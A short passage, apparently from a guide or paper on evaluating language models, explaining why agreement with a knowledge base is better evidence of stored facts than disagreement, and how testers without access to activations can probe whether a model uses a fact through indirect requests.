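| Use | Nothing, because the test ends with the answer |

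Even when a test measures only accuracy, a match with the knowledge base is better evidence than a mismatch. Matches on many facts, in a test with equal numbers of true and false statements, are hard to explain unless the model has stored the information in some form. A mismatch may occur because the model doesn't know the fact, because of the question's wording or a role the prompt assigns, or because the model knows the fact but its answer doesn't reflect it.

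Testers without access to a model's activations can get some evidence about whether it uses a fact by making a request that depends on the fact without stating it. In an example from Ren and colleagues, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should give directions to Paris when someone in the south of the country asks how to get to the capital.
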